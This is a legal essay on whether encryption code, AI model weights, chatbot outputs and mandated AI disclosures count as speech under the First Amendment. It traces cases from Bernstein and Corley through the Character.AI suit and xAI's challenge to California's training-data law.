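Philip Karn, an engineer, brought the simplest challenge to the encryption rules. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code printed in it. The department said its rules did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and officials classed it as a "defense article", so he needed a licence to export it. The subtitle of Karn's web page about the lawsuit, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, is "Only Americans Can Type!", which refers to the fact that anyone abroad could have bought the book and typed in the code.

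Karn lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., found that the rule was content-neutral and passed intermediate scrutiny. He called Karn's constitutional claims "meritless" and thought the dispute belonged to the president and Congress. After the government moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in January 1997 so that the trial court could consider the new rules. Looser rules in January 2000 made published source code effectively free to export, and Karn agreed to let the court dismiss the case as moot. A trial judge's opinion binds no other judge, so *Karn* is weak precedent.

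In the best-known case, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He built it around a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that this was absurd, because anyone could build an encryption method from a hash function. He described Snuffle in an academic paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them, although it exempted the paper after he sued.

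In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, struck down the licence requirement by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. She held that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedures. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application but could refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

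The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. She added that expression should not lose its protection because it is slightly functional. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, for example, and she argued that this should not let the government license speech.

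Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow, writing, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." She left open whether object code has any protection and whether the export rules were content-based. The facts also favoured Bernstein. His source code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one, and the government offered no evidence to rebut expert testimony that cryptographers communicate in source code.

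Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who received encryption code wanted to encrypt things with it and had no interest in reading it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, wrote that Nelson's point about the code's function was valid.

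The decision stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed the rules and the case went back to the trial court. Another litigant, Peter Junger, said in a statement in LinuxSecurity's *the bernstein cryptography case is dismissed* that the government told the trial court it would not enforce the restrictions against Bernstein. Other courts have cited the withdrawn opinion, but it is not binding precedent.

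Junger's case set a more lasting precedent. He taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, including the code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version that contained the software. A trial judge ruled against him, holding that encryption source code was too functional to be protected speech.

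In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, disagreed. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It said that courts should consider the code's function later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must then show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially.

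The Sixth Circuit never applied that test to the export rules. It accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, found the record inconclusive, and sent the case back for a decision on the newly relaxed rules. Junger then settled because, as he explained in the LinuxSecurity statement, he did not want to risk the victory he had. *Junger* therefore remains binding in its circuit on whether source code is speech, but leaves open whether requiring a licence to export it is constitutional.

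The publisher lost in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a copyright case. Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and a program called DeCSS could remove the encryption. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on the magazine's website. The studios sued under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing tools for defeating copy protection.

The Second Circuit (2001), which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, defined speech broadly. It said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. It also reasoned that a program can be speech even though it needs a computer, just as a recipe can be speech even though it calls for an oven. Yet the judges upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it.

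The judges reasoned that a recipe has no effect until a cook reads and follows it, whereas a program can act after a single click and spread its results around the world. Code therefore has both speech and nonspeech components. The order targeted only DeCSS's ability to make a computer unlock a film, so it was content-neutral. The judges compared it to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The order passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because Corley had suggested no way to let programmers read the program without also giving the world a working copy. *Corley* is still good law, and it is the most useful of the four cases for a government that wants to restrict dangerous software.

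### Expression and function

The export cases had very similar facts but different results. The Congressional Research Service (2001) concluded that the outcome generally depended on whether the judges saw encryption software as essentially expressive or functional. The *Corley* court treated code as both. Under its approach, a court can accept that software is partly speech and still apply only intermediate scrutiny if the government regulates the software because of what it does. Later courts have mostly taken this approach. In 2022, for example, the D.C. Circuit rejected another First Amendment challenge to the copyright law at issue in *Corley*.

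The Second Circuit also distinguished between a programmer's possible audiences. Instructions to the computer are never protected, messages to the program's user only sometimes are, and messages to another programmer have the best claim to protection. As an example of unprotected messages to users, the court cited its earlier *Vartuli* case, about software that generated instructions to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow the instructions with "no second-guessing", so the court let regulators make the sellers register, because the product as marketed left no room for the customer's judgment.

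Without a distinction of this kind, almost anything could count as speech, because almost anything conveys information about itself. The law professor Orin Kerr made this objection to *Junger* soon after the ruling (quoted in Rozenshtein (2024), *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Kerr wrote that giving someone a padlock to take apart is the best way to explain how it works, and that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. His objection defeats the broadest reading of *Junger*, but Bernstein had better evidence than a padlock-maker would, since he showed that cryptographers regularly write to each other in source code.

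### The argument that weights are speech

No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. On 28 October 2026, Vagle (2026) still called the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

The claim became prominent in 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Another comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, cited the encryption cases to warn that courts might strike down export controls on weights. The full argument runs as follows:

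1. Computer code is speech.
2. Model weights are like computer code.
3. A law that requires a licence before publication is a prior restraint.
4. Courts presume that prior restraints on speech are invalid.
5. Courts should therefore presume that a licence requirement for publishing weights is invalid.

The claim that "code is speech" goes further than the cases, which support only the claim that some code is speech. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says *Bernstein* stands for the "downright banal" proposition that something can be speech even if it is code. This weakens the argument considerably, because a defender of open weights has to show that weights resemble the kind of code that is protected.

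Most of the disagreement is about the premise that weights are like code. Rozenshtein argues that programmers write source code partly for each other, whereas weights mainly control how a machine acts. He notes that an expert learns nothing from reading the list of weights, even for a toy model. He concludes that weights are closer to object code, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left out of its ruling.

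Both sides can cite *Corley*. The judges said that ease of understanding was irrelevant and that experienced programmers can and do read object code. But they also tied the protection of instructions to whether they convey information a human can comprehend. Interpretability researchers have had some success using other software to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. If that work progresses, the claim that nobody can understand weights will become less convincing.

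Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, does not compare weights to code. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) treats weights as data and uses "algorithm" only for the instructions that a computer runs on that data. He argues that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human writing. People chose what went into that collection, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis therefore thinks courts should treat language models as pure speech and apply strict scrutiny to laws that target them. This would give weights stronger protection than the source code received in *Junger*.

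Paradis also has a good reply to the complaint that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the marks on a CD either, and the First Amendment protects music, which may have no meaning that can be put into words. But a CD player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, while a model's weights don't normally reproduce the writing it learned from. They produce new answers to requests that the developer never saw, and the answers can contradict each other. Paradis accepts this difference but doubts that it matters under existing doctrine. A court would have to decide that point for the first time.

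Changes in training since 2024 have weakened Paradis's argument in one way and strengthened it in another. Developers now do much of their training by rewarding models for succeeding at programming and other computer tasks, which is less like compiling an anthology. They also train models to follow written principles about character and values, which looks more like editorial judgment than anything Paradis described.

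*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 paper, takes a middle position, concluding that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably does not protect the weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical governance team published the paper, describes it as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise. Given the precedents so far, the paper's distinction between algorithms and weights seems more likely to persuade a court than Paradis's strict scrutiny or the slogan that all code is speech.

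Even Rozenshtein allows exceptions. The government could not ban a video game just because players receive it as object code, and a ban on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use a model. He thinks this rarely matters, because most people use AI through services that never give them the weights. Another exception is publishing weights to protest AI regulation, which would be expression, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

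**A licence is a prior restraint.** If weights are speech, a rule that nobody may publish them without permission closely resembles the export rule challenged in *Bernstein*. The government would probably compare the licence to a building permit, another Supreme Court example. A newspaper needs a permit to build a printing plant, but courts don't treat that as a press licence because everyone who builds needs one. The Ninth Circuit rejected this comparison for encryption because the export rules applied directly to what scientists wrote. A licence for weights would also apply directly to publication, so the comparison works only if weights are not speech.

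However, a later Supreme Court decision weakens *Bernstein* on procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for large park events, the justices held that content-neutral permit schemes need clear standards and effective court review, but not all of the *Freedman* safeguards. The export rules in *Bernstein* would fail even this easier test.

Prior restraints are presumed invalid, but a legislature can improve its chances of overcoming that presumption by writing a better law. Vagle concludes that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, because deadlines and a right of appeal would burden the government little and would protect developers from arbitrary officials even if the Constitution didn't require them. Anthropic's draft bill offered some of this protection by requiring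 a court order to halt a model.

The government can also overcome the presumption on national security grounds, but only by showing that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". This standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, and the Ninth Circuit repeated it in a footnote. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a trial judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The government would rarely meet the standard for a general-purpose model, because most people who download it will do nothing harmful with it.

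### The First Amendment criticism of SB 1047

Critics of SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier-model bill, used the argument against it. The version that passed the state senate would have required developers of the most expensive models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded the possibility of extreme hazards, such as help with biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people, or to take precautions against such uses. A developer that could not certify a model as safe would have had trouble releasing its weights, because developers can't enforce precautions on other people's computers.

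The critics argued on constitutional grounds that restricting weights was censorship of code, citing *Bernstein*, and that restricting what a model could produce was censorship of its outputs. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein answered them in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, although they disagreed among themselves about whether the bill was good policy.

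On weights, they argued that the bill regulated models for what they can do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code. They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They said the bill would be unconstitutional if the state rejected every safety certificate unread or deliberately set a standard nobody could meet, as would a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government.

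The replies are persuasive for a bill that targets weapons and mass casualties, but they address its size threshold less completely. SB 1047 identified the models it covered largely by the computing power used to train them, and Paradis objected that limiting a language model's size burdens the speech inside it, whether or not the model is dangerous. Even a judge who accepted that weights are speech might treat the threshold as content-neutral, because it does not favour one opinion over another. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the courts never considered either claim.

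Step 3 of the argument applies less clearly to SB 1047, which relied mainly on developers' own certifications and did not require official approval before every release. A duty to test and certify can still burden speech, but courts' special hostility to prior restraints applies most clearly when a developer must wait for official approval.

### A licence for open weights under both tests

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires a federal licence to publish the weights of any model that breaks into more than half of 100 simulated company networks in a government test. The Commerce Department must decide within 60 days, refuse a licence if publication would substantially increase the risk of serious cyberattacks, and promptly defend any refusal in court. Papers, source code and weaker models are exempt.

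If weights are not speech, a court can easily uphold the law. The case is harder if the court decides that they are at least partly speech, because it must then choose between the two kinds of scrutiny.

The government would argue that the law is content-neutral, like the ban on skeleton keys. The test supports this argument because it measures an action, breaking into a network. A test for biological weapons would be riskier for the government, because an examiner might measure danger by judging how useful the model's written answers were, which looks much more like regulating content.

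Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing attacks on hospitals and power grids is plainly a substantial government interest, and it is unrelated to suppressing ideas. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same standard and upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States.

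The government would find it harder to show that the licence reduces the harm. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and an American licence does not stop a Chinese company from publishing. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

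These figures give a rough estimate of how long refusing a licence would keep attackers from having an open model as capable as the one refused. If an American company wants to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones, the delay is perhaps four to seven months, provided that the gap stays the same. If its model is three months behind the best closed ones, the delay is one to four months. If its model is no better than a Chinese model that anyone can already download, there is no delay, and the law would probably fail the *Junger* test in that case.

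A few months may still be valuable if software companies use them to find and fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. Congress could strengthen the law by requiring a licence only for models that are clearly more capable than any open model already available. The threshold would rise as open models improved, and the government would have to show that each refusal did some good.

The law must also avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. Opponents would suggest punishing the attackers instead, but the Second Circuit rejected a similar suggestion in *Corley* because a content-neutral law need not use the least restrictive means. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A refusal therefore has to come before release. With its exemptions and deadline, the law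 would probably survive intermediate scrutiny as applied to a model well ahead of its open rivals.

The law would be much less likely to survive strict scrutiny. A court might well accept that preventing catastrophic cyberattacks is a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. But the government would have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. A judge could ask why it didn't simply require 60 days' notice so that software companies could prepare, or limit the weights to vetted researchers. The judge could also ask why a law meant to keep dangerous models away from attackers leaves them free to download Chinese ones. The law would probably fail unless the government had unusually strong evidence about the particular model.

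The procedures matter under either test. If Congress dropped the court review and replaced the cyberattack standard with a power to refuse anything inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", the phrase in the old encryption rules, it would repeat the faults the Ninth Circuit found in *Bernstein*.

### When nothing is published

Now suppose the same company offers its model only as a closed service. Congress requires it to pass the network test, or add safeguards, before opening the service to the public. The law doesn't block publication of the weights, because the company isn't trying to publish them. Its engineers can still write papers and share source code.

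The encryption cases offer little help to the company. Karn, Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to distribute code to other people. The company wants to keep its weights secret and charge people to use them, which makes it look more like an operator of a regulated service. It could still argue that the rule restricts the model's answers or forces the company to make statements, but those claims don't depend on whether weights are speech.

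The EFF uses the encryption cases against the June 2026 order on Anthropic's closed models, but they fit poorly because nobody was trying to publish the weights. Users may still have had a right to receive what the models produced, and the EFF's complaint of retaliation could succeed even if code had no protection. The code-as-speech defence against regulation is most useful to developers of open-weight models, but most American frontier models are closed.

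### What a stronger test case would need

In June 2026, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, called for moving beyond "code is speech" and building stronger test cases. The encryption cases give some idea of what those would need.

A good plaintiff would resemble Bernstein. A university researcher might publish the weights of a modest model with a paper on how the model stores facts, so that other scientists could check the paper's claim by examining and altering particular weights. The weights would then be part of a scientific discussion. The case would be stronger if an official refused permission without giving a reason or a deadline.

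A company that releases a frontier model for millions of people to run would be a much weaker plaintiff, because Judge Nelson's objection fits it well. Most of those people want to use the model and will never look at its weights. A judge could rule for the researcher on the narrow ground Nelson proposed, that the law is invalid as applied to academic work, and still require the company to get a licence. The researcher's case is easier to win, but winning it may do little to protect the releases that regulators most want to stop.

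## AI outputs and compelled disclosures as speech

A company that keeps its weights private gets little help from the encryption cases, but it can make two other arguments. The first is that a model's answers are speech, so a law that restricts them restricts speech. The second is that a law requiring the company to publish facts about its model compels speech. The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak, so courts may apply the same tests to a law that dictates a company's words as to one that forbids them.

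Both claims could affect far more regulation than Bernstein's did. A safety law for chatbots has to restrict some of their outputs based on content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that if these outputs are protected speech, the most effective safety laws would have difficulty surviving strict scrutiny. Disclosure laws are milder because they let a company release whatever it likes. If strict scrutiny applies to them too, very little AI-specific regulation will be easy to defend.

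### Whose speech a chatbot's answer might be

A chatbot has no rights of its own. As Salib points out, current law protects the speech of human beings, and companies have speech rights only because of the people behind them. Anyone who argues that a chatbot's output is protected must therefore identify a person whose right is at stake. If a student asks a chatbot whether rent control works, it could be the developer's right to express a view, the student's right to use a writing tool, or the student's right to read the answer. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson relied on all three in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), and thought the users' rights were probably more important than the developers'.

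Developers do make choices that affect the answer. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), a court filing by two civil-liberties groups, lists many of them, including selecting the training data, paying people to grade draft answers, writing rules for the model and giving it standing instructions. The best example in the brief is the chatbot Grok, which brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to the brief, programmers had instructed it to emphasise this message. If so, somebody deliberately used the chatbot to show users a particular claim, which is hardly different from printing a leaflet.

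Nobody at the company decided what the student should read about rent control. Salib argues that developers build AI systems to express almost anything, including opinions the developers would reject. He says a chatbot's answer is no more its developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'.

Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, turned this gap into a general rule: output is a person's speech only if that person knows what it contains at the moment of speaking. A programmer who writes rules by hand can meet this condition. In machine learning, however, training produces the rules, and the rules produce probabilities that are sometimes wrong. Their main example is a social media platform that uses a trained filter to remove hate speech. The filter will inevitably miss some hateful posts, and the platform can't know in advance which ones. They conclude that the First Amendment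 doesn't protect any machine learning output.

This rule seems too strict. A radio station that broadcasts live phone calls doesn't know what the next caller will say, yet few people would deny that the programme is speech. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group even though they had admitted almost everyone else and had no single message. CDT and EFF add the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot whose rules were all written by Joseph Weizenbaum. He couldn't have known everything it would produce, because it often quoted the user's own words.

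A more useful question is whether a law suppresses something the developer wanted to convey. A law against instructing a chatbot to favour one political party would do so, but a law against detailed recipes for nerve agents mostly would not, because developers already tell their models to refuse such requests. OpenAI's published rules, which the brief quotes, forbid these recipes.

At least one judge has been sceptical of algorithmic speech, in a case about social media feeds. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge called a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests and not free speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a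 platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. A chatbot that adapts to each user could also look like a mirror, but unlike a feed, it writes new text.

The student's right to speak matters more for other requests. If the student asks for a polite email telling a neighbour to turn the music down and sends it, the email is the student's speech, just as a president's address is the president's speech whoever drafted it. But Salib is right that people usually ask chatbots questions because they want something they hadn't thought of. CDT and EFF apply the idea of user expression too broadly when they extend it to a journalist whose prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to describe secret, destructive desires. They argue that the answers reflected his wish to create such speech, although he hadn't noticed he was giving instructions and the answers astonished him.

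The third claim, the student's right to read the answer, is the strongest because it doesn't require anyone to identify a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The ruling protected the First Amendment rights of the American readers, even though the foreign authors had none to assert.

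*AI + 1A*, a 2026 paper by Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom, makes a broad version of this argument. Barthold argues that AI outputs are information, that the public has a constitutional right to receive them, and that restrictions on them are based on the assumption that citizens can't think for themselves. He thinks most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI, are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny.

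Salib accepts that readers have an interest here, so he and Barthold mainly disagree about how strongly the Constitution protects it. Salib compares regulating AI outputs to regulating listening or loudspeakers, which burdens speech only indirectly and usually faces intermediate scrutiny or less. A law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would almost certainly fail under either view. But the choice of test matters for a rule that makes chatbots refuse a wide range of questions about viruses, including many that biology students ask innocently. A court could uphold that rule under intermediate scrutiny, but strict scrutiny would push the legislature towards a narrower one that might miss some dangerous answers.

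Even full First Amendment protection has limits. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. AI developers don't intend to, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a developer is liable when its chatbot helps a criminal despite its efforts to prevent that.

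### The Character.AI ruling

The best-known ruling on chatbot speech came from a wrongful-death case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the companion service Character.AI, and Google, which had ties to it. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She claimed that the service was defective and the companies negligent. The companies argued that holding them liable would violate their users' right to receive the chatbot's speech.

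Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) "are speech". She left the question open, so people who cite her as ruling that AI output isn't speech overstate her decision.

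The lawyers had argued about whether speech requires human intention. According to the National Constitution Center, Garcia relied partly on *Texas v. Johnson*, the 1989 flag-burning case, to argue that a speaker must intend to convey a particular message. Character Technologies replied that this requirement doesn't apply to "pure speech". In a brief supporting Garcia, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a language model generates text statistically, without human intent or expressive purpose. The company had the better reading of the flag case, because courts use the intention test to decide whether an act such as burning a flag counts as expression. They don't normally require it for words, though this leaves open whose words the chatbot's output was.

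The law professor Eric Goldman harshly criticised Judge Conway's ruling in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought strings of words were obviously speech, and that she could sensibly have questioned only who was speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises her use of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett had asked whether a platform that leaves moderation to AI is still making a human editorial choice, but Conway was considering the rights of readers, for whom a human editor matters much less. This objection is a good one, because if *Lamont* protects readers even when the author has no rights, the absence of a human author shouldn't automatically defeat the readers' claim.

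Conway also treated the service as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. Goldman called this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The distinction seems workable for a missing age check or a missing button for reporting problems, but it is much less workable for a complaint that a chatbot was too affectionate, since the affection consists of words.

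CDT and EFF asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal so that a higher court could decide whether such output is protected, but they took no position on who should win. No higher court ruled on the question. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases, and Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

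Other lawsuits may produce a clearer answer. In a suit against OpenAI, a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and disputes that the First Amendment protects the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). xAI, the maker of Grok, has sued over a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law wasn't narrowly tailored, but reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to bring such an urgent case.

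### Whether an agent that acts is speaking

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it do things such as send payments or run programs. The model itself produces only text. To pay an electricity bill, for example, it writes a command containing an amount and an account number, and ordinary software carries it out. A lawyer could therefore argue that everything an agent does is speech.

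That argument would protect too much. A thief who types a stolen password into a bank's website also produces only text, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects the theft. Under the test from the flag-burning case, an act counts as expression if the person intends to convey a particular message and observers are likely to understand it. Paying an electricity bill meets neither condition. Even if a court treated the agent's command as partly speech, *Corley* would still favour the government, because the Second Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny to a restriction aimed at what code does.

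The same program can be speech when an AI agent shows it to a student and an act when the agent runs it on a hospital's server, and governments can forbid running it there without restricting the speech. A law could therefore require human approval before an agent transfers more than $10,000, and the company would have little basis for a free-speech defence.

Some of an agent's actions are expressive, though. An agent might post its user's political opinions on a hundred forums or donate to a candidate. The Supreme Court has long treated campaign contributions as partly protected by the First Amendment, and the user doesn't lose that right by delegating the task to software. But most of the agent actions that worry governments, such as break-ins and unauthorised payments, convey no message, so the claim that outputs are speech is a much better defence for a companion chatbot than for an agent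 that attacks networks.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an illustrator might learn from the summary which sources a developer used, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

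xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to obey. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

The result depended heavily on whether the summaries count as commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a sale. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel other kinds of speech, but for commercial speech they use one of two easier tests, each named after a Supreme Court case. Under *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The more lenient test, *Zauderer*, lets the state require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information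 if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people compare products. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that the state was really trying to influence its models' opinions, and quoted a complaint about biased data. Bernal replied that the complaint came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the text of the law.

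The judge then applied *Central Hudson*, reasoning that the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* mainly for misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the summaries. But he also said that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning after both sides had produced more evidence, so California's early win did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The law's modest demands may even hurt its defense later, because the state has to show that the information is useful, and a summary vague enough to put little burden on a developer doesn't tell consumers much.

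xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. The company, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The law's defenders quoted there expect California to win but fear the consequences if it doesn't. Free-speech advocates are not all on xAI's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, which litigates for free speech, argued that the public needs more transparency from AI companies and that such laws help people make informed decisions as citizens.

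### What the case implies for safety reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 also requires them to disclose publicly how they assess and reduce risks. A broad ruling that compelled disclosures face strict scrutiny would threaten both laws, though a narrow ruling on training data might not affect them.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* why the danger is real even if California wins. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit has since applied strict scrutiny to two other California laws. One made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and the other made online services assess the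 risks their products posed to children. The court also rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, but it upheld a rule requiring shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines for mobile phones.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. A law could safely require a developer to disclose which tests it ran, the results and how many serious incidents it recorded. It would be riskier to require an estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and riskier still to make the company print a warning it doesn't believe. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk at least as much as they do about glyphosate. A duty to publish the company's own safety policy falls between these cases. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing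 moderation policies, but a safety law may also require the company to write the policy.

Safety reports are also harder to defend as commercial speech than training-data summaries. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them to choose a product. A company buying a coding assistant has little reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. If a court decides that the report protects the public and has little to do with the sale, it may apply strict scrutiny by default. The state would then have a stronger reason for its law, since preventing mass deaths is a more compelling interest than helping shoppers. It would still have to show that public reports reduce the danger and that no less restrictive measure, such as testing by government experts, would work as well.

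### Right-to-compute laws

Some opponents of AI regulation would rather not depend on whether judges regard software as speech. In April 2025 Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law, sponsored by the Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov. It protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The law bases this right on both property and free expression, combining the free-market and civil-liberties strands of 1990s cyberlibertarianism.

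The law uses much the same language as strict scrutiny. State and local restrictions on private computing in Montana must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Suppose a city required a licence to run an open-weight model on a home computer. A resident challenging the rule under the First Amendment would first have to persuade a court that it burdens speech. Under the Montana law, the resident would only have to point out that the city was restricting the lawful use of a computer, and the city would then have to justify the licence. The law can also protect the use of an agent that pays bills, which the First Amendment would not.

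The law still allows a good deal of regulation. It protects only lawful purposes, so hacking a hospital remains illegal. It lists several interests that count as compelling, including action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes and control of nuisances caused by data centres. It also requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to have a risk-management policy. Disclosure rules are probably less vulnerable to challenge under the law than licensing rules, because a company that has to publish a safety report can still use its computers as it likes.

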